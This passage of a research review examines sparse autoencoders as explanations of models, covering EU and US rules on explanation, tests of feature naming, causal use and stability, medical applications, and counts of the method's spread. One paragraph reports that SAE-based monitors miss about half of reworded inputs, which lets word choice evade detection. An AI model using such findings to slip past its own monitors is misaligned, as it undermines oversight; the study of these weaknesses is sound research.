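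The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, medical devices remain in the high-risk regime and must comply by the later date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

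The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people rights over automated decisions. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed step-by-step description also falls short if it isn't concise and intelligible.

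A diagram of forty SAE features could fail for the same reason. The court suggested that companies could instead tell people how much a change in their personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by changing the applicant's income and rerunning the model, without looking inside it. Metzger and colleagues consider SAEs more informative than LIME and SHAP, but those two methods explain a model by changing its inputs, which is closer to what the court described.

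Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR. An opinion on the AlgoSoc site calls its added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argues that it could still be useful. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks the EU for clear guidelines on the right in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*. It wants companies to disclose the logic and factors behind a decision, which is less than an account of a model's activations.

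In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published non-binding transparency principles for devices that use machine learning, jointly with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles recommend giving users information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that is available.

Under US law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images, such as the X-ray model MAIRA-2, can't qualify. For software that works with text, a company might offer SAE features as the basis, but a doctor could more easily check the patient's data and the relevant treatment guideline.

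None of these rules requires a company to explain a model's internals. A company could use an SAE as supporting evidence, but it would have to show that the explanation was accurate and that readers could understand it.

### Four conditions for an explanation

An SAE explanation tells a doctor why a model made a decision only if it meets four conditions. Each needs its own test:

| Condition | How to test it | Question in the heart-failure example |
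|---|---|---|
| The feature has the right name | People use the name to predict where the feature is active | Is the "enlarged heart" feature also active on other heart problems? |
| The model used the feature for this decision | Change the feature for this patient and rerun the model | Would the model still conclude that the patient has heart failure? |
| The explanation covers enough of the decision | Compare the features on display with everything else that affected the output | Did the patient's age or sex also matter? |
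| The reader decides better | Compare doctors who see the explanation with doctors who don't | Do doctors notice more of the model's mistakes? |

### Whether the names are right

Medical experts have tested feature descriptions in at least one study of text. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to medical retrieval, the task of finding relevant medical texts. Five experts read the descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their average judgement was correct for 27 of the 30. All three errors were among the 15 cases in which the feature was active, which suggests that some descriptions were too narrow.

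This is good evidence that SAEs can produce features that medical experts understand. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. A doctor would see whichever features were active for the patient, including badly named ones. When Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly all the features of MAIRA-2, very few had accurate descriptions.

Doctors may also disagree about what to name a feature. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "chest pain," "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). One physician might call it a heart attack and another unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but hasn't died. They recommend recording such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. They estimate that training one SAE on a language model costs $1,000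 to $4,000, and that trying several sizes and sparsity levels can easily cost more than $10,000, not including physicians' pay.

### Whether the model used the feature

An active feature shows that the model's activation contains some information, but the model may not have used it. Researchers can check by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu and colleagues found that removing features strongly affected how well the model assigned medical codes.

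The training data for the SAEs behind some of these results included padding, filler that makes texts equally long, and the researchers thought this had produced many medically irrelevant features. Only about 500 features accounted for many of the results, yet removing features still had a large effect. When the researchers trained better SAEs, the ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same. An SAE can therefore pass this test even if many of its features are poor explanations.

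Tests of average performance also provide little information about one patient. Bouzid and colleagues' pleural effusion edit shows that a feature can influence MAIRA-2's reports. To find out whether it influenced a particular report, they would have to remove it for that X-ray and see whether the text changed. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran this kind of test on individual questions by editing MedGemma's phrasing feature, and the edit restored the original answer in only a minority of cases. When an answer doesn't change, the feature may still have influenced it, because other features may carry the same information.

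### How much of the decision the explanation covers

A short list of features is easy to read, but it can leave out the features that decided the outcome. For example, a hypothetical classifier might diagnose pneumonia when its features' contributions add up to more than zero. If its three strongest features contribute 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7, and twenty weaker ones together contribute −2.9, the total is −0.1 and the model rejects pneumonia. A display of only the top three features would suggest that the model had diagnosed it.

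In a classifier like this, the software could at least report how much it had left out. In a deep network, later layers combine the features in complicated ways, so their contributions can't simply be added up. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE describes only one layer, and whatever its reconstruction misses may also affect the decision.

Studies often measure coverage with a figure that is easy to overinterpret. Wesp and colleagues searched for similar scans using only the five strongest features of each image. For BiomedParse, the images they found had an average similarity of 0.95 to the original, compared with 0.98 with the full activation. They describe this as preserving 97.7% of retrieval quality. But a single feature scored 0.93, so the measure barely distinguishes a very incomplete description from a nearly complete one. A diagnosis could also depend on a small detail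 that hardly affects the similarity between images.

People can sometimes predict a model's output without seeing everything it uses. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) simplified the last layer of an image classifier until each class depended on 39 features on average. Online workers saw five patterns for a class and chose the image that matched them best. With the simplified classifier, workers could often identify the image that the model preferred, even when that image belonged to a different class. The study used no SAEs or clinicians, and the simplified classifier was right on only 57.65% of test images.

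### Whether people decide better

Being able to predict what a model will do doesn't mean knowing when to disagree with it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients in written case descriptions with help from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in some cases. The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm. The explanations weren't SAE features, but the result shows why explanations need to be tested separately, since a doctor may accept a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

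Among the SAE studies of X-rays, Abdulaal and colleagues came closest to this kind of test, but their radiologist saw only finished reports. Metzger and colleagues cite no trial in which doctors made better decisions after seeing SAE features. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a review of AI in cancer research, recommends studies that follow clinicians at work and measure how explanations change their confidence and treatment decisions. Such studies would also need to record whether the decisions were right, since an explanation can make a clinician more confident in a wrong decision.

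An auditor's decision is different because it concerns the model's behaviour across many patients. An auditor has time for further experiments and, like a researcher, can treat a feature as a clue. An auditor would want to know about general faults such as MedGemma's sensitivity to phrasing. Ghassemi and colleagues also still supported using explanation methods for this kind of auditing.

The 2026 EU regulation makes such audits easier for some systems. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, can order companies under its direct supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them. It can also appoint independent auditors, who could train an SAE themselves if they had access to a model's activations. Metzger and colleagues cite no submission to a regulator that relied on an SAE. Most submissions are confidential, so companies may have used SAEs without outsiders knowing.

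## Whether the features survive testing

A feature can't explain a model's decision if it reflects something else, such as patterns in the data, a chance match in a very large dictionary, or the random starting values of SAE training. Researchers check for these problems by comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones, training the same SAE more than once, and comparing features with concepts people have labelled. Most of this work is on language models, but researchers have now run versions of all three tests on image models.

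### Random dictionaries

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They set part of an SAE to random values, trained only the rest, and measured how much worse it scored. If it scores about as well as a fully trained SAE, the scores can't show that training found anything meaningful. They used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 73,728 features and three partly random versions:

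- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- With a frozen encoder, what each feature responds to stays random. Training adjusts only the feature's threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

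The table shows averages over three runs of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Classification is how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a profession, and guessing scores 50%. The editing score measures whether swapping feature strengths can change one fact in the model's output about Paris, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| | Variance explained | Classification | Editing score |
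|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate the features. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%.

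The paper's abstract reports that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, but this takes whichever random version did best on each measure. No single random version matched the trained SAE on all of them. In the paper's significance tests, the trained SAE did better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can still teach it a good deal. In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma 2 2B's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular concept, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The decoder's directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but that lets them tilt far enough to reach 0.6 with the concept, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows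 a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept, the editing score fell to 0.681 and classification to 63.7%.

The frozen decoder's classification score is harder to dismiss. Its directions stay fixed during training, yet its best feature for a concept classifies nearly as accurately as a trained decoder's. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. This is also true in any study that searches a large dictionary for the feature that best matches an annotation, so a match is weak evidence until researchers know how well a random dictionary would do.

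Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with 20 active on average. When some directions were much rarer than others, every type of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Real activations may behave differently, and TopK did not have the same advantage on Gemma. The experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

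For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared existing SAEs for four layers of CLIP with completely random ones by looking at the pictures that activated rare features. Some trained features at two of the layers showed clearer concepts, while many at the other two were ambiguous. The team did not score this comparison, so it gives little indication of how often the features are meaningful.

### Untrained networks

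Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on EleutherAI's Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they replaced each word's vector in a trained model with new random numbers every time the word occurred, so the model could not recognise the word.

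A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the highlighted words in a passage had activated a given feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that features from their shuffled one-layer model were mostly uninterpretable.

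A random network can produce describable features because text is sparse before it reaches the network. If an activation is a weighted sum of a few word directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but keeps the same few words at the same strengths, so an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that this structure can also survive the nonlinear steps, but they did not settle whether it fully explains their results.

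Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, whatever the layer, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. SAEs therefore do find something networks learn in training, but a good score for a feature's description doesn't prove that the feature was learned.

### Training the same SAE twice

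An SAE's weights start as random numbers that depend on a seed. If an SAE finds the concepts that a model really uses, the choice of seed should hardly affect what it finds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. The features come in no particular order, so the researchers matched each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

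The two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and the two trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Smaller dictionaries and longer training increased the overlap. L1 SAEs also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, so the field gave up some repeatability when it moved to TopK for better reconstruction.

Some of the features missing from the other run were meaningful. In one SAE, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the legal feature. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

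Paulo and Belrose also learned that DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. If two of these SAEs have similar features, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared across runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

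The unstable features were rarer and usually less important. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions became. Removing stable features did much more damage, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their rarity. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable features).

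Although the unstable features differed between runs, they lay in much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues think SAEs often learn different directions within a shared subspace. Similarly, any position on a flat map can be described using either north and east or northeast and northwest as axes.

This means unstable features are not pure noise, but it doesn't help much in deciding what any of them represents. The shared region is also large; its effective dimension is about 60% of the activation's length. More practically, researchers can collect the features that recur across several SAEs and use them to start a new one. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had more repeatable features.

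The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE designed for 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched it under strict rules. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction may therefore stop improving long before the features settle. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting both the reconstruction error and how many features recur across seeds.

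### Moving an edit from one run to another

Fel and colleagues had already reported unstable dictionaries for vision models when they proposed *Archetypal SAE*. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) asked a question closer to what SAE users need to know: if removing a feature changes the image encoder's output, does removing the matching feature from another run's SAE change it in the same way?

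Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different parts of an image, so comparing directions isn't enough. Li removed a feature from one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, another image encoder trained with captions, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's final output. He then removed the matching feature instead and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error compares the two over a set of images:

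$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

An edit counted as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25. A second edit that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much gives an error of exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs of features per setting. Between 12% and 70% of the edits carried over from one feature to its match, depending on the setting. None did when he used SAEs with random directions or shuffled the pairs. Matched features therefore share real effects, but in the worst setting a published edit would probably fail with a newly trained SAE. More data might improve these figures, because he trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, or at most about a million patches.

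Li also found a quick way to predict which edits would carry over. Predictions based on what the two features add to the activations at the edited layer were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, compared with up to 3.4% for predictions based on the features' directions. He had planned to check whether features that passed kept the same name in the other SAE, but his image labels covered too few features.

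### Concepts that people have labelled

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by researchers in Germany and France, tests SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 on two collections of labelled photographs. CUB contains birds labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. The researchers used the F1 score from the protein studies to measure how well the images on which a feature is active match the images that have a given label.

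One concept may be spread over several features, so the researchers also score features in combination. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One feature is active on 60 of them and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.75. A second is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on five other photographs. Together they cover 90 of the 100 with five mistakes, which raises F1 to 0.92. The method keeps adding the feature that helps most until the score stops improving. The researchers then subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance.

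A feature can match a label without representing it. For example, if most striped bellies in the collection belong to one species, a feature for that species would score well as a match for "striped belly". The researchers therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one way, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A second score, TAPAScore, measures whether the features matched to "striped belly" switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear.

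Of the scores tested, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The researchers found that a larger dictionary matches the labels better but tends to respond less accurately to the edited images, and they recommend moderate sizes. Their method can only check for concepts on the list, so a feature that matches no label may still represent something real.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the usual measures with a test of whether an explanation predicts a feature's activity. They trained SAEs for DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer on CUB, 100 classes of ImageNet and Caltech 101, a set of object photographs. A captioning model described each image patch, so a language model could explain and score the features as Cunningham and colleagues had done for text. The researchers checked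 this score against people's judgements in a user study.

Reconstruction, sparsity, several properties of the dictionary and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate with the new score or with one another. A vision SAE that scores well on one measure may therefore score poorly on the others. Some of the disagreement could come from the new score, which depends on the captions and on two steps performed by a language model. Still, reporting only one of these measures gives little evidence that people would understand the features.

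### Which studies in biology and medicine ran these tests

Protein researchers were among the first outside language research to use an untrained network as a control. Some medical researchers have since done the same, but repeated training is much rarer.

| Study | Random or untrained control | Repeated training | Human labels for checking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou (proteins) | Yes, ESM-2 with shuffled weights | None known | Swiss-Prot |
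| *RumiFold* (proteins) | Yes, an untrained dictionary | None known | Protein annotations |
| Brixi and colleagues (genomes) | None known, though they used scrambled DNA | None known | Genome annotations |
| Kalra and colleagues (genomes) | None known | None known | Verified true and false variants |
| Wesp and colleagues (body scans) | Yes, a random copy of BiomedParse | None known | Organ labels |
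| Renzulli and colleagues (chest X-rays) | Only shuffled names | None known | None known |
| Abdulaal and colleagues (chest X-rays) | None known | None known | None for single features |
| Bouzid and colleagues (chest X-rays) | None known | None known | None known |

In the three studies that ran an untrained control, comparing features against specialist labels distinguished trained models from untrained ones. Variance explained barely distinguished them in Wesp and colleagues' study. The single-amino-acid features that Simon and Zou found in a shuffled ESM-2 resemble the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

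Testing a feature on scrambled DNA can show that it depends on the order of the bases. It can't show that Evo 2 had to learn the pattern before an SAE could find it, which is what a comparison with an untrained network tests.

Failing to repeat the training matters most when the dataset is small. Abdulaal and colleagues had only about five chest X-rays, each providing one activation, for every feature in their dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues studied only language models, so nobody knows how many of the X-ray features would reappear in a second training run, but the language-model results are a reason to check before a hospital relies on them.

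### Which uses a failed test would damage

These results most undermine the use safety researchers first had in mind, mapping all the concepts in a model. If a second run shares only 30% of the first run's features, neither map is complete. Training more SAEs helps only slowly, since each of the nine that Paulo and Belrose trained still had many features the others lacked. Rare concepts are the hardest to recover in both the artificial data and the repeated runs, and a dangerous concept that seldom appears in ordinary text would probably be among them.

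Monitoring can also fail even when a feature is labelled correctly. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features stayed active in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. At $k = 128$, a monitor built on such a feature would miss about half of the reworded cases, a serious problem if the people it monitors choose their words to avoid detection.

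A doctor or an auditor has less reason to trust an explanation if retraining the SAE gives a different one for the same case. Steering depends less on whether a feature is the model's true unit, because the operator can check the resulting pictures or recommendations. Li's results suggest that the operator should repeat those checks after training a new SAE.

Unreliable features do the least harm when biologists test the resulting hypotheses in a laboratory. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism found inside a model only provides hypotheses about the outside world, which researchers must confirm with independent evidence. If an SAE feature suggests where an enzyme binds a sugar and an experiment confirms it, the binding site is real even if no other SAE has that feature. But unreliable features still cause biologists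 to waste more experiments on false leads. Retraining the SAE with several seeds is usually cheaper than an experiment, so biologists could first test the features that recur and treat the others as less promising.

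## How large the spread is

Counting the database results for "sparse autoencoder" in each year is an unreliable way to measure the spread. The name is older than the method that safety researchers developed, and many researchers, especially in biomedicine, still use it in the older sense.

### Two networks with one name

In May 2024, the same month Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a group at Hainan Normal University in China published a sparse autoencoder of the older kind. In *Prediction of miRNAs and diseases association based on sparse autoencoder and MLP*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) predicted which diseases are linked to which microRNAs, short RNA molecules that turn down the activity of genes. They started with a table of 495 microRNAs and 383 diseases that had a 1 for each of 5,430 known links and a 0 everywhere else. They used an autoencoder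 to compress each microRNA's row of 383 numbers into 128, and did the same for each disease's column of 495. A small neural network then made the predictions from the compressed numbers and data on how similar the microRNAs and diseases are to one another. It was right for 94.61% of the pairs they tested.

This autoencoder learned from a table of data, not from another network's activations, so it had no model to explain. It also compressed its input, whereas a modern SAE usually has more features than the activation has numbers. Sun and colleagues tried sizes from 8 to 512 and chose 128 because it gave the best predictions, without needing to know what any of the 128 numbers meant.

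The older kind also defines sparsity differently. Sun and colleagues added this penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\sum_{j} \left[\rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the target activity and $\hat\rho_j$ is the average activity of unit $j$ over the whole dataset. With a target of 0.05, a unit that averages 0.05 adds nothing to the penalty, and one that averages 0.2 adds about 0.09. The penalty depends only on the average, so a unit that sits at 0.05 on every input has the same penalty as one that is fully on for 5% of inputs and off for the rest. TopK and the L1 penalty instead act on each input separately, which is why only a few features of a modern SAE are active on any one input.

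Researchers used the older kind of sparse autoencoder for interpretation as well as prediction. In *Learning a hierarchical representation of the yeast transcriptomic machinery*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2016) trained a sparse autoencoder with four hidden layers on 1,909 measurements of gene activity in yeast. They then compared the genes linked to each unit in the first hidden layer with the genes that known transcription factors control, and reported a nearly one-to-one match. Simon and Zou used much the same logic eight years later when they compared protein features with Swiss-Prot, but they were interpreting a model of proteins rather than an organism.

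Some papers belong to both literatures. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the sparse autoencoder as a general-purpose network and tests it on images as well as language-model activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs trained for one subject area, cites both Simon and Zou's protein study and a study that used an older-style autoencoder to classify cancers from microRNA data.

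Counting the two kinds together overstates the number of modern SAE papers and can understate their growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers publish 200 papers a year on the older kind, while papers on the modern kind rise from 10 to 100 a year. A keyword search would find 210 papers in the first year and 300 in the second. The second total is three times the number of modern SAE papers, and the total grows by 43% while modern SAE papers increase tenfold.

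### Counting by citation

A better count would collect every paper that cites either of the two 2023 papers that introduced the modern method, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues. This would exclude all earlier papers. It should also exclude most recent papers of the older kind, because someone who compresses a table of microRNAs has little reason to cite work on language models. The count would still include papers far from language, such as *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) and *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which both cite Cunningham and colleagues.

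Someone would still have to read the results to exclude the many papers that cite the founding work in passing, or to criticise it, but never train or use an SAE. They would then sort the rest by the kind of model whose activations the SAE was trained on, and divide each year's count by the field's total output, because most fields are growing anyway.

A citation count would also miss some papers. A hospital team might learn the method from a later study and cite only that one, so the list of founding papers should probably include Templeton et al. and Gao et al. Bricken et al. published on Anthropic's own site, and citation databases cover such pages poorly.

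Papers often appear as preprints before they appear at a conference. Lamsiyah and colleagues, for example, date Cunningham and colleagues' paper to 2024 and Gao and colleagues' to 2025, each a year after it first appeared. A count based on conference versions would therefore place the start of the spread about a year too late.

### The published counts

Three studies come close to measuring the spread, but each counts something else:

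| Study | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | SAE studies of language processing chosen for a survey | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66, to 12 October |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" at five conferences | 13 | 27 | 100 | Not covered |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Results for "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database | 9 | 23 | Partial year | Not covered |

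Lamsiyah and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and an archive of language-processing papers. They collected 199 records, merged five duplicates and kept 138 studies that fitted their scope. Theirs is the only one of the three counts restricted to SAEs, and it avoids the problem of the older kind because people checked each study. But they warn that their yearly totals are not a growth curve. They chose studies to support an argument about methods, and they date each one by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that reached a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025.

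Of the 138 studies, 61 were mainly about the method itself, either designing dictionaries or working with features. Another 17, or 12%, were mainly about safety and alignment. That share was 11% in both 2024 and 2025 and 14% in 2026, so safety was already a minority topic among these studies before DeepMind's announcement, and its share did not shrink afterwards. The label records only each study's central contribution, so a study of circuits by a safety team would count under circuits.

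The second count, from Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), covers 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by five large AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They used software to extract key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, then merged variants into standard labels. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, rose 3.7-fold in 2025 and appeared at three of the five conferences.

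Some of that rise comes from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 14,399 papers in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability's share of all papers still rose 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%, or about one paper in 200. For comparison, 2,101 papers in 2025 had labels related to diffusion models. The mechanistic interpretability label also covers research on neurons and circuits that uses no SAE, and it may miss SAE papers with other keywords.

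Khanbayov and Kurban expect the topic to grow further, perhaps to 300–500 papers a year by 2027. They selected it using a rule based on recent growth and spread between conferences. When they tested the rule on older data, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged later tripled, so the forecast is weak.

### Why search terms fail

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, ran into these difficulties when they tried in spring 2025 to chart the growth of mechanistic interpretability. They call one "exclusion", where a search misses relevant papers that don't use the term or that appeared on blogs and forums that databases don't list. They call another "broadness", where a search returns papers from other fields that use the same words differently. In PubMed, the main medical database, most results for "mechanistic interpretability" were about mechanisms in the body, including a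 study of a brain tumour that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model. Web of Science returned relevant results, but very few.

Databases can miss many papers. For 2024, Web of Science returned 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability across the scientific literature, while Khanbayov and Kurban counted 27 at five conferences alone. The two counts use different methods, but a complete count of the literature should be at least as large as a count of part of it.

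A search for SAE papers also returns papers on the older kind of autoencoder, and it misses papers whose titles and abstracts use other terms, such as "dictionary learning".

Reading titles by hand helps only partly. The researcher Alice Rigg made a public list of interpretability papers submitted to ICLR 2025 by searching for ten terms, including "sparse", "sae" and "feature", and skimming about 4,000 titles. *Discover-then-Name*, by Rao and colleagues, has none of those terms in its title.

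### First papers by field

The date of a field's first paper is easier to find than the number of papers in it. Besides the larger fields, there are scattered studies in smaller ones:

- **Speech and other sound.** *AudioSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to models that process audio.
- **Neuroscience.** *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* uses them to relate an artificial network to the brain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists a study of foundation models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.
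- **Scientific images.** *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* is concerned with finding things in images that nobody specified in advance. Its reference list includes a 1987 book on the butterflies of Costa Rica and an earlier study that used dictionary learning on models of microscope images.
- **Business.** Molinari and colleagues published a 2025 conference paper on using SAEs to compare companies.

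The table below is a sample found by search. A field's first SAE paper may be earlier than the date listed, but not later, since an earlier paper may exist under another name. There may well be SAE papers in fields missing from the table, such as weather forecasting, astronomy, robotics or time series.

| Field | Earliest paper found | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2023 | Fel and colleagues, who included an SAE among several methods |
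| Language models | September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Tissue slides | 2024 | Le and colleagues |
| Medical coding | 2024 | Wu and colleagues |
| Image generators | 2024 | Surkov and colleagues |
| Chest X-rays | October 2024 | Abdulaal and colleagues |
| Recommender systems | November 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Proteins | November 2024 | Simon and Zou |
| DNA | February 2025 | Brixi and colleagues, with Goodfire |
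| Comparing companies | 2025 | Molinari and colleagues |
| Neuroscience | June 2025 | *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* |
| Microscope images | By November 2025 | The study cited in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Speech and audio | February 2026 | *AudioSAE* |
| Single cells | 2026 | Kendiukhov |
| EEG recordings | 2026 | The study listed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* |

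Which work came first also depends on the definition. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2018 precedent for text, in which Trifonov and colleagues learned sparse, interpretable vectors for whole sentences.

At least nine of the fifteen fields had a paper on sparse autoencoders before DeepMind's announcement in March 2025. The first papers on chest X-rays, recommender systems and proteins appeared within about two months of one another in late 2024. Most of the fifteen fields therefore took up the method while safety researchers were still enthusiastic about it.

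### After March 2025

SAE research outside safety continued after the announcement. Biohub's dictionary for 6.8 billion proteins and Wesp and colleagues' study of body scans both came out in 2026, and several of the smaller fields have no known paper from before the announcement. None of the three published counts can show whether the pace rose.

The 3.7-fold rise mostly reflects papers that researchers finished before they could have reacted to DeepMind's announcement. Of the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, only NeurIPS took submissions for its 2025 meeting after March. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's searches end in the spring of 2025.

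Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey covers the right period, and one row of it hints at the spread. The number of studies on speech, or on models that combine text with images or sound, rises from none before 2025 to one in 2025 and 11 in 2026. But the survey is about language processing and includes such studies only as extensions, so it leaves out proteins, genomes, recommender systems and most of medicine. Some of its 2026 entries are also older than that, such as Heap and colleagues' paper on random networks, a version of which appeared in 2025.

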